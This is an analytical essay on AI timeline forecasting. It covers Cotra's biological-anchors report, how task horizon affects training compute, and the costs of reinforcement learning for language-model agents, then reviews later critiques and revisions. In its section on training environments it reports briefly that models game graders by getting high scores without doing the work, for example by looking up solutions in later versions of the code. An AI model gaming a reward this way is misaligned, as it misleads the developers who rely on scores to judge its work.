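In the digit task, even an untrained network guesses right about one time in ten, so it gets useful feedback from the start. An agent that has to finish a long project before receiving any reward may never finish it by chance. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which only one exact sequence of actions succeeds and the agent gets no feedback on its progress. With two possible actions at each step, a random agent needs about a million attempts on average to complete 20 steps and about a trillion to complete 40. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no fixed multiplier for the horizon could describe it.

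Landmarks greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the agent gets a signal after every five correct steps and can work on each stretch separately, it needs about 32 attempts per stretch, or 128 for all 20 steps. Real tasks fall between these extremes, and most have partial successes that an engineer could reward. The amount of training data a long task requires therefore depends mostly on how far apart the signals are, and much less on the time from start to finish.

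Extra data doesn't always make up for a long horizon. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with offline reinforcement learning, which uses fixed recordings of earlier behaviour. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None solved all four difficult tasks, and performance often stopped improving well below the maximum. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest.

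Park and colleagues blame accumulating errors. Many of these methods estimate the value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one, so errors pass backwards along the chain and build up. They tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock that requires between 256 and 4,096 correct choices in a row. A method that based each estimate on the situation 64 steps ahead did better on long locks than one that used the situation one step ahead. On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the chain improved much more with additional data.

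Much of the difficulty of these tasks came from the algorithm, so a forecaster who had seen only the standard methods might have greatly overestimated the data they required. Shortening the horizon has limits, however. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a method learns only from recordings cut into pieces of fixed length, good and bad strategies can look identical, even with unlimited data, because some consequences are visible only over the full length of the task.

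### The exponent matters more than the horizon

Hilton and colleagues also measured how the best model size grows with the compute budget. If the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power e, the data has to grow as the number of parameters to the power 1/e − 1. Cotra calls this second exponent α, and her value of 0.8 corresponds to an e of about 0.56.

The largest network that Hilton and colleagues trained had about 134 million parameters, but their fits of model size against compute stop at about 16 million or lower. Going from a network with 3 million parameters to Cotra's transformative model, with 3e14, is a hundred-million-fold increase. The last column shows how much the training compute grows over that distance at each exponent:

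| Environment | Exponent e | Implied α | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, lowest | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1e20 |
| Language | about 0.50 | 1.0 | 1e16 |
| Procgen, highest | 0.65 | 0.54 | 2e12 |
| Digits, lowest | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1e12 |
| Dota 2 | about 0.76 | 0.32 | 3e10 |
| Digits, highest | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1e10 |

The top and bottom rows differ by ten orders of magnitude, which is about 40 years on Cotra's trends. Her three horizon ranges together cover only nine orders of magnitude.

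Hilton and colleagues warn readers not to take the fitted exponents literally. They took snapshots of each model during a single training run, but an accurate measurement can require a separate run for each compute budget, with its own learning-rate schedule. A similar shortcut for language gave an exponent of about 0.73, and DeepMind's more careful Chinchilla experiments later gave about 0.50. In the table, that correction would raise the growth in compute from 9e10 to 1e16. Hilton and colleagues think better measurements might give an exponent of about 0.5 in every domain, but they call their evidence inconclusive.

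The measured exponent for digits also fell as the horizon grew, from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256. But the larger networks hadn't trained long enough at long horizons to give a reliable figure, and Hilton and colleagues think the true exponents there are probably higher. If the fall were real, longer horizons would increase training requirements proportionally more for large models than for small ones, and a single multiplier would misrepresent their effect.

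### Can a forecaster use the rule in practice?

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on whether the compute needed to learn a task depends on the task's horizon length and on the model's size raised to an exponent common to all tasks. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it only after months or years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. The paper tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't be used to estimate the compute for transformative AI, for two reasons.

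A forecaster could measure a task's horizon by fitting scaling laws to it, but this takes many training runs with the right method and careful tuning. Even OpenAI's researchers had made mistakes in such experiments, and the results would hold only for existing training methods. The forecaster could instead estimate the horizon from how long the task's feedback loops must be, but this probably gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company gets most of their feedback long before the annual results, but nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter parts or how much each part matters.

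The other reason is that engineers rarely train a model on the final task alone. They can start with a related task or with gradually harder examples, and do only a little training at full length. Multiplying all the data by the final task's horizon then overestimates the compute. The reviewer suggested estimating each phase of training separately, with its own horizon, but had not tested this.

In the comments, a reader said the main problem was the exponent. The review included a graph of exponents from published scaling studies, and the reader judged their plausible range to be 0.3 to 1.6. Cotra's forecast has about 1e14 data points. The reader estimated in their head that an exponent of 0.3 would reduce this to about 1e7 and an exponent of 1.6 would raise it to about 1e24.

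A spread of 17 orders of magnitude overstates the uncertainty. The calculation applies each exponent to the whole parameter count, as if the curves met at a network with one parameter. Researchers fit these laws to real networks, so the curves should meet near the sizes they tested. Starting from a language model with 1e10 parameters, the same range of exponents gives a spread of about six orders of magnitude at 3e14 parameters. That is still a lot, and extrapolating from the much smaller networks in Hilton's experiments leaves far more room for error.

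The reviewer replied that the main difficulty was estimating the factor for the horizon, not the exponent. They thought theory and the Chinchilla result made it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to parameters. They also thought that trying to improve on Cotra's broad short, medium and long ranges for the horizon was probably not worth the effort. The reviewer leaned towards shorter horizons, because researchers had already turned many long problems into short ones. The reader agreed, and said this was a large part of why they expected advanced AI much sooner than Cotra did.

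A more recent experiment shows how much a curriculum can reduce the training needed. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on artificial logic puzzles. The model had to decide which of four statements followed from a set of facts, and the researchers controlled the depth of the proof, meaning the number of reasoning steps it required. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth. The exponent was 1.05 for puzzles with only "if–then" rules and 2.60 for puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

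For puzzles with "if–then" and "and", the exponent depended on how the training examples were chosen. It was 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest puzzles, 1.70 with an even mix of depths, and 1.33 with a curriculum that gradually went deeper. A tenfold increase in depth therefore multiplies the training steps by about 230, 50 or 21, respectively. Even with the curriculum, the number of training steps grows faster than the depth, whereas in Cotra's formula the number of data points doesn't grow with the horizon.

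The comparison isn't exact, because deeper proofs are harder as well as longer, and Cotra's formula accounts for difficulty partly through model size. But the puzzles also show why training still needs some long examples. In the richest logic, models trained on proofs of up to 12 or 14 steps could solve somewhat deeper ones, but they did little better than guessing at about three times their training depth.

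## What does reinforcement learning on long tasks cost for today's language-model agents?

Companies already train language models on two very different horizons. Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and may write many thousands of tokens before an automatic grader scores the result.

Most current methods train a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model try each maths problem 16 times and subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The algorithm then makes the choices in the right attempts more likely. If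 all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Splitting the anchor

Instead of using one average horizon, a forecaster can give each phase of a language model's training its own term, as Epoch AI's reviewer suggested:

training FLOP = (6 × N × D) + (8 × N × T × E)

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, T the number of tokens per episode, and E the number of episodes. Each pretraining token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter. A reinforcement-learning token takes about 8, because generating it requires another forward pass.

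The horizon in pretraining is one token, or about a fifth of a second at human reading speed. In reinforcement learning it is the whole episode. Cotra's scaling law ties the number of data points needed for training to the size of the network. But pretraining has already set the parameters using trillions of one-token data points, and the law doesn't determine how many episodes the model needs afterwards. A forecaster has to get that number from experiments.

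### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The budget depends on four assumptions:

- The model has 49 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4.
- It uses 100,000 tokens per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, gave this as the average for the most advanced training tasks at the time, though not how long those tasks take people.
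- Writing a token and learning from it costs 8 FLOP per parameter. This leaves out the grader, the environment, and the computation that relates each token to earlier text.
- A million episodes are enough.

One episode then takes 49e9 × 8 × 1e5, or about 4e16 FLOP, and a million episodes take about 4e22 FLOP. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, puts the pretraining of recent models at around 1e25 FLOP. A million hour-long episodes would add about 0.4% to that.

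A month of work is about 167 hours. If the model keeps using tokens at the same rate, a month-long attempt uses about 17 million tokens and 6.5e18 FLOP. A million attempts use 6.5e24 FLOP, roughly two thirds as much as pretraining.

The token count may be too low. Erdil and colleagues expected the average to reach half a million tokens within a year. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half, nearly seven times the assumed rate. At that rate, the month-long budget would rise to about 4e25 FLOP.

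Cotra's formula gives a far larger total for the same horizon of one working month:

| | Cotra's formula | Illustrative budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second of work | 1e16 | 1.1e13 | 900 |
| Seconds per episode | 6e5 | 6e5 | 1 |
| Number of episodes | 6.5e14 | 1e6 | 6.5e8 |
| Total FLOP | 4e36 | 6.5e24 | 6e11 |

The budget's FLOP per second is about 20 times the 5e11 for Mistral Large 4 at reading speed. The agent uses 28 tokens for each second a person would work, instead of 5, and the budget includes the compute used for learning, which Cotra's F does not.

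Episode length is the same in both columns, so it contributes nothing to the gap. Using Cotra's long-horizon median of a year would widen the gap by a factor of about 50, which is much smaller than the factors of 900 from FLOP per second and 650 million from the number of episodes. Adding 1e25 FLOP of pretraining to the budget hardly changes the comparison.

The number of episodes is also the least certain figure. Cotra's scaling law requires 6.5e14 episodes to train 3e14 parameters, whereas the million is a guess about how much practice a pretrained model needs. The calculation estimates the resources needed for a million month-long attempts, but it can't show that a million would be enough.

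### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Khatri and colleagues provide the best published data on this, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented case with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the model succeeds 40% of the time at C_mid, 56% at ten times that compute, and just under 60% at a hundred times.

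In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000, and the results closely followed the extrapolation. They updated the model 7,400 times in that run. At the study's standard batch of 768 attempts per update, that would be 5.7 million attempts, and the true total was higher because this run used larger batches. So a million episodes is not an unreasonable number, although these attempts were normally limited to about 14,000 tokens each.

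Raising that limit to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling to a level that shorter episodes probably could not have reached with any amount of compute. The ceiling also depended on details of the method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, since it implies that enough data will always train the model.

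Another result is evidence against her scaling law, in which larger networks need more data. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. The two models were also pretrained differently, so size may not explain the whole difference. But if a better pretrained model needs fewer episodes, using more compute for pretraining reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

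These results all come from problems whose answers a program can check, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agent tasks for future work.

Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing that the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

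Developers could afford such increases because reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ord supposes that o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase for o3 would then have raised total training compute to only 1.1 times that of pretraining. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase from that level would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

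Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is limited. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better methods also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their own recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, though the comparison was run at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

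I trust the direction of Ord's finding more than the figure of 10,000. Even if the illustrative budget has to grow 10,000-fold, a month-long horizon requires 6.5e28 FLOP. That is too expensive at today's prices, but still almost eight orders of magnitude less than Cotra's 2020 formula gives.

### One bit per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord makes a theoretical argument about how much a model can learn from each unit of compute. He measures the feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. Identifying one token among the 100,000 or so that a language model uses takes about 16 bits. But for most of pretraining, the model can already guess much of what comes next, so each token provides about 3 bits.

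A task that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit of information, however long it takes. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an episode of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for an episode of a million. Pretraining gives more than a million times as much information per token as the longer episode.

In the illustrative budget, a million episodes give at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Month-long episodes give no more information than hour-long ones but use 167 times as much compute. Pretraining the same model with 1e25 FLOP would take about 34 trillion tokens and supply around 1e14 bits. An episode gives a full bit on average only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, the average is only about 0.14 bits, because most episodes end in failure, and an expected failure provides little information.

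Reinforcement learning has plainly improved reasoning models despite this, and Ord doesn't claim otherwise. He is describing the most a model could learn, and it may learn less from either kind of training. He also notes that some bits matter more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. His best guess is that low information mainly limits breadth, so reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it practises but brings fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

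*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, argues that reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but they all concern success at the task. Pretraining pushes the parameters towards predicting every detail of a text, and most of those details have nothing to do with completing a task. The essay notes that, even on the same data, a model trained to imitate its own successful attempts usually improves less than it does with reinforcement learning, although imitation gives it a signal on every token.

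On this account, a few bits are enough when the model is already close to the behaviour the developer wants, but would not be enough to teach it English. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the later tasks, so that it can sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning begins. The essay is presented as speculation and contains no measurements, but it explains why systems such as OpenAI Five, which learned from random starting parameters, needed so much more practice than current language models do. Its conclusion that the gains are narrow matches Ord's.

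An episode can yield more than one bit. The grader can give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from one score. The grader can also score the work along the way. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of training environments, lists process reward models, which score each step, as a way to assign credit on long tasks. If a grader gave one useful bit after each hour of a month-long task, the attempt would yield 167 bits, and each bit would take no more compute than in an hour-long task. This works only if the grader can assess after an hour whether the work is going well.

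Developers can also train on shorter tasks and rely on the skills transferring to longer ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a longer horizon alone made training severely unstable, because the models struggled to find successful sequences of actions and to work out which actions had helped. Shortening the horizon stabilised training, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions of the tasks. This supports the idea that much of the training for a long task can happen on short ones.

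The information argument does not by itself explain Ord's slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve gets flatter only if efficiency falls during training, which can happen when answers get longer as the model improves. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many attempts. Developers can avoid some of this loss by limiting the length of answers.

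### The price of a hard task

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. He assumes that a developer makes 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, but says he isn't sure of the exact numbers.

Erdil and colleagues get a higher figure. They assume 64 attempts per task and half a million tokens per attempt, at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4's output. The attempts at one task then cost $480 in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks and gains if developers think expensive ones are worthwhile. xAI's price may also be well above its computing costs.

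Khatri and colleagues had about 52,000 training problems, so 5.7 million attempts come to about 110 per problem, or nearly 300 if every update used their largest batch. Both numbers are within Greenblatt's range. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's post thought Greenblatt's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low because a run might have 10,000 attempts (100 updates with 100 attempts each), but a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks.

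His price per attempt is less realistic for longer tasks. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt in the illustrative budget costs $1.50 if it lasts an hour and $250 if it lasts a month. A million attempts would cost $1.5 million for hour-long tasks and $250 million for month-long ones. With 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, the compute for one month-long task would cost $25,000 to $250,000.

A FLOP count understates how long reinforcement learning keeps the chips busy. Generating attempts accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP in the budget, but *APRIL* (2025) reports that it takes more than 90% of the running time. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. If the learning step runs as efficiently as pretraining, reinforcement learning occupies the chips at least seven times as long as pretraining with the same FLOP would.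 The month-long budget would then take as much chip time as nearly 5e25 FLOP of pretraining.

### How long an attempt takes

A developer can pay to run more attempts at once, but can't pay to make one attempt much faster. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the model finishes an hour-long task in 17 minutes and a month-long task in about 46 hours. The developer then updates the model and starts the next round. The 7,400 updates in Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take 86 days at 17 minutes per round and 39 years at 46 hours per round.

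Developers can overlap the rounds. Khatri and colleagues let the chips that generate attempts use a version of the model up to eight updates old. Doing the same here would cut 39 years to about five. Going much further is risky, because reinforcement learning on language models tends to become unstable when the attempts come from an outdated version.

The alternative is to make fewer updates and use more attempts for each. A hundred updates with 10,000 attempts each would still use a million attempts in total. At 46 hours per round, the updates would take a little over six months, or less than a month with the same overlap. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that strong gains can appear in as few as ten updates, so a hundred may be enough for a narrow skill. Attempts also vary in length, and a few slow ones can hold up a whole batch. *APRIL* describes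 a method that starts more attempts than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and continues the unfinished ones in a later round.

These times assume that the model never has to wait. If a task includes a week-long laboratory experiment or a negotiation with a person, faster chips don't shorten that part. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that training on very long episodes will require major discoveries and better infrastructure, and links such training to continual learning, in which a model improves as it interacts with the world.

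### Where the tasks come from

A developer also needs environments for the model to practise in. An environment might be a copy of a company's code or a working imitation of a website, and each task in it needs instructions and a grader. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that imitation websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, or $20,000 for rare and especially complex software tasks.

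A large developer can afford many tasks at these prices. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that over a year.

Interviewees were more worried about quality. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up the solution in later versions of the same code, and making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing. Suppliers said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

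Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time before training on it. Even at 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 27% chance of containing no successes, and the model learns nothing from such a group. A developer therefore can't start with month-long projects that the model never completes, however much compute is available. The model first has to become able to succeed occasionally, through pretraining, mid-training or shorter tasks.

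When a model never succeeds at a task, the developer also has to find out whether the task is possible, for instance by having another expert solve it without seeing the answer. At Greenblatt's rate for a software engineer, this check costs about $100 for an hour-long task and about $16,700 for a month-long one. Checking 10,000 month-long tasks would cost $167 million, not far below the $250 million for a million attempts at them. Designing the tasks would cost extra.

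AI systems may lower this cost by building environments themselves. Greenblatt guessed in September 2025 that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environments, and that AI might be able to do most of that work on its own about three years later. He expected AI to help substantially before then, but saw no particular reason for the supply of environments to jump suddenly.

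## How has the method fared since 2020?

Cotra's weighted anchors gave a 10% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her personal median was about 2050, and she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. Open Philanthropy had wanted to know whether the chance within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, and her estimate was just high enough to count.

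### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting speed-up would soon produce the more capable systems. For example, if human researchers need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that make the field ten times faster could build it in one.

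A model that only does AI research can be smaller than one that does science in general, and Cotra thought it could learn with a shorter horizon. She noted that code contains much of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment. She still hadn't seen networks learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need to, which removed much of her case for long horizons. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain with a horizon near one second, compared with her earlier short-horizon median of 32 seconds.

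Another change was to her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. She had assumed 1e17 FLOP, but now thought the true figure was nearly ten times higher, partly because large companies pay less for chips than the rental price she had used. Given the trends she assumed, this brings the date forward by about four years. She also expected growing investment, and eventually AI itself, to speed up research, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations.

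The largest change was to the target, and it would have lowered the compute requirement even if nobody had trained another network after 2020. Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her estimates. Most of her friends expected AI soon, which pushed her toward shorter timelines, but a large revision would make her previous work look worse, which gave her a reason to change her estimates less.

Ajeya Cotra's more recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, around the start of 2026, she said that AI able to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave this a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and near-complete automation of AI research a 10% chance. By August she judged that AI was reaching the milestone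 tasks she had chosen 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. She warned against mechanically raising the probabilities of the two larger milestones in response, because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

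Cotra attributes Moravec's mistake to leaving out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is more fundamental, because the date AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available compute from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about how much a mind would require, and a better estimate of the brain's FLOP/s doesn't provide that.

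Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when a computer can run on 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and comparing them by computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about those differences. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps during a quick act of perception and compensates by doing a great deal in parallel. A chip can do billions of sequential steps. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse, so an AI might need far fewer operations than a brain.

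Yudkowsky's other argument concerns algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model represents as a halving of the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. He expects researchers to replace the method, not run the same one with less compute. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He considers it absurd to conclude that someone with 50 times the compute could reproduce any 2021 system using methods from 2006, before deep learning worked well.

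He also thought the forecast was too late, because new methods would probably learn less like evolution, which works by blind trial, and more like a child, who learns a lot from each experience. He was suspicious of the 2020 report's median near 2050, since people have joked for decades that forecasts always put AI 30 years away.

### The replies

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had allowed for other routes to transformative AI. He argued that if developers can afford a brute-force route by some year, they may already have found a cheaper one, so that year is a soft upper limit. He makes the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The reply also says that the report gives people who expect AI sooner for unrelated reasons no argument for changing their minds.

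The upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender, given decades of further work. He would also take the comparison with watts seriously if AI performance had improved steadily with power use and was becoming insect-like at an insect's wattage. He thought AI performance had followed that kind of pattern with computation.

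The best evidence on algorithms came from chess. In a discussion collected by Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, and modern hardware would have made the winning program's compute more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware contributed more by this measure. But software matters far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because adding compute to the old program barely helps.

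A discount therefore describes how much less compute it now takes to repeat an old achievement. Cotra's requirement is an estimate of the compute needed to achieve something new with 2020 algorithms, and Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger there. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, offered a partial answer. Researchers tend to find better algorithms once they have enough compute to experiment with, so compute can predict progress even when that progress depends on a new method. Alexander was persuaded enough to say that the report should change a reader's forecast by more than zero.

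Since then, developers have kept scaling large networks trained by gradient descent, and no replacement of the kind Yudkowsky described has appeared. They have added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. Models have gone well beyond GPT-3, but because of these additions, nobody has cleanly tested his guess about the plain GPT design. His doubts about using the brain as a yardstick look better supported, since current models do hours of skilled work at around a thousandth of the brain's estimated FLOP per subjective second, or less. He also seems to have been right that 2050 was too late an estimate.

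A later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, is harsher. It claims that badly reasoned timelines, with Cotra's report as the main example, controlled funding and crowded out saner views. Her report gave early dates some weight, but a funder who relied on its median would have planned for a much longer wait than most forecasters now expect.

### Which inputs were wrong?

Alexander's 2026 article *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits the forecast. It relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's framework to include AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's more recent figures.

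Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and hardware prices. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. If a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that amount doubled every two and a half years, $1 billion would buy 4e26 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP. Some of this agreement is luck, because with the corrected 2020 price the same budget would have bought nearly ten times as much compute.

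Professional forecasters did no better than Cotra. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute took predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including 80 with strong forecasting records, and put them into Cotra's model. With the strong forecasters' inputs, the model gave only a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070. By 2023, some of these forecasters' predictions for prices and spending already looked wrong, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

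Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs. Developers have been training their largest models for longer, which increases the compute used in a run even if the number of chips stays the same.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress comes to about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's is 200%, or a threefold improvement each year. Her main source was a measurement of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 70% a year. She chose a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She had spent less time on this input than on any other, and said that readers might reasonably adjust the measured rate upward instead.

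Alexander argues that the classifier task was too easy. Researchers had already found most of the ways to match a 2012 network with little compute, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. He reports that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so no single rate applies to all tasks.

The threefold figure is also uncertain for language models alone. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The table below starts with Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, adds five years of algorithmic gains since 2020, and keeps Cotra's trends for spending and prices. It shows when effective compute would reach her medium-horizon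 median of 3e34:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain, 2020 to 2025 | Year that effective compute reaches 3e34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 4 times | 2044 |
| 1.8-fold (slow end) | 20 times | 2037 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 240 times | 2032 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end) | 4,100 times | 2029 |

Changing this one input from Cotra's value to Epoch AI's brings the date forward by about 12 years. Even the slow end of the interval brings it forward by seven. This supports Alexander's view that algorithmic progress was the most damaging error, though the calculation assumes that gains measured on language models carry over to a model thousands of times larger.

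Physical compute has also been growing faster than in Cotra's long-run trends, at about 3.6-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this makes effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. With these inputs, Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve. Under the lifetime anchor, she allowed only a hundredfold reduction in the compute requirement by 2100. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they reach that limit in a little over four years.

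Some critics saw the weakness early. nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for such inputs, although she had used wide distributions for the training requirement. Using the spread in the table above would have put more probability on the early 2030s.

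Alexander says the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and removing all but the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. The average is therefore stable, but that doesn't show that 3e34 FLOP is the right requirement, and a forecast date near 2030 can't confirm that figure before 2030.

### Testing the anchors against what models can do

METR's measurements are a different kind of check. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates fall within Cotra's medium range for H, which has a median of 8.8 hours.

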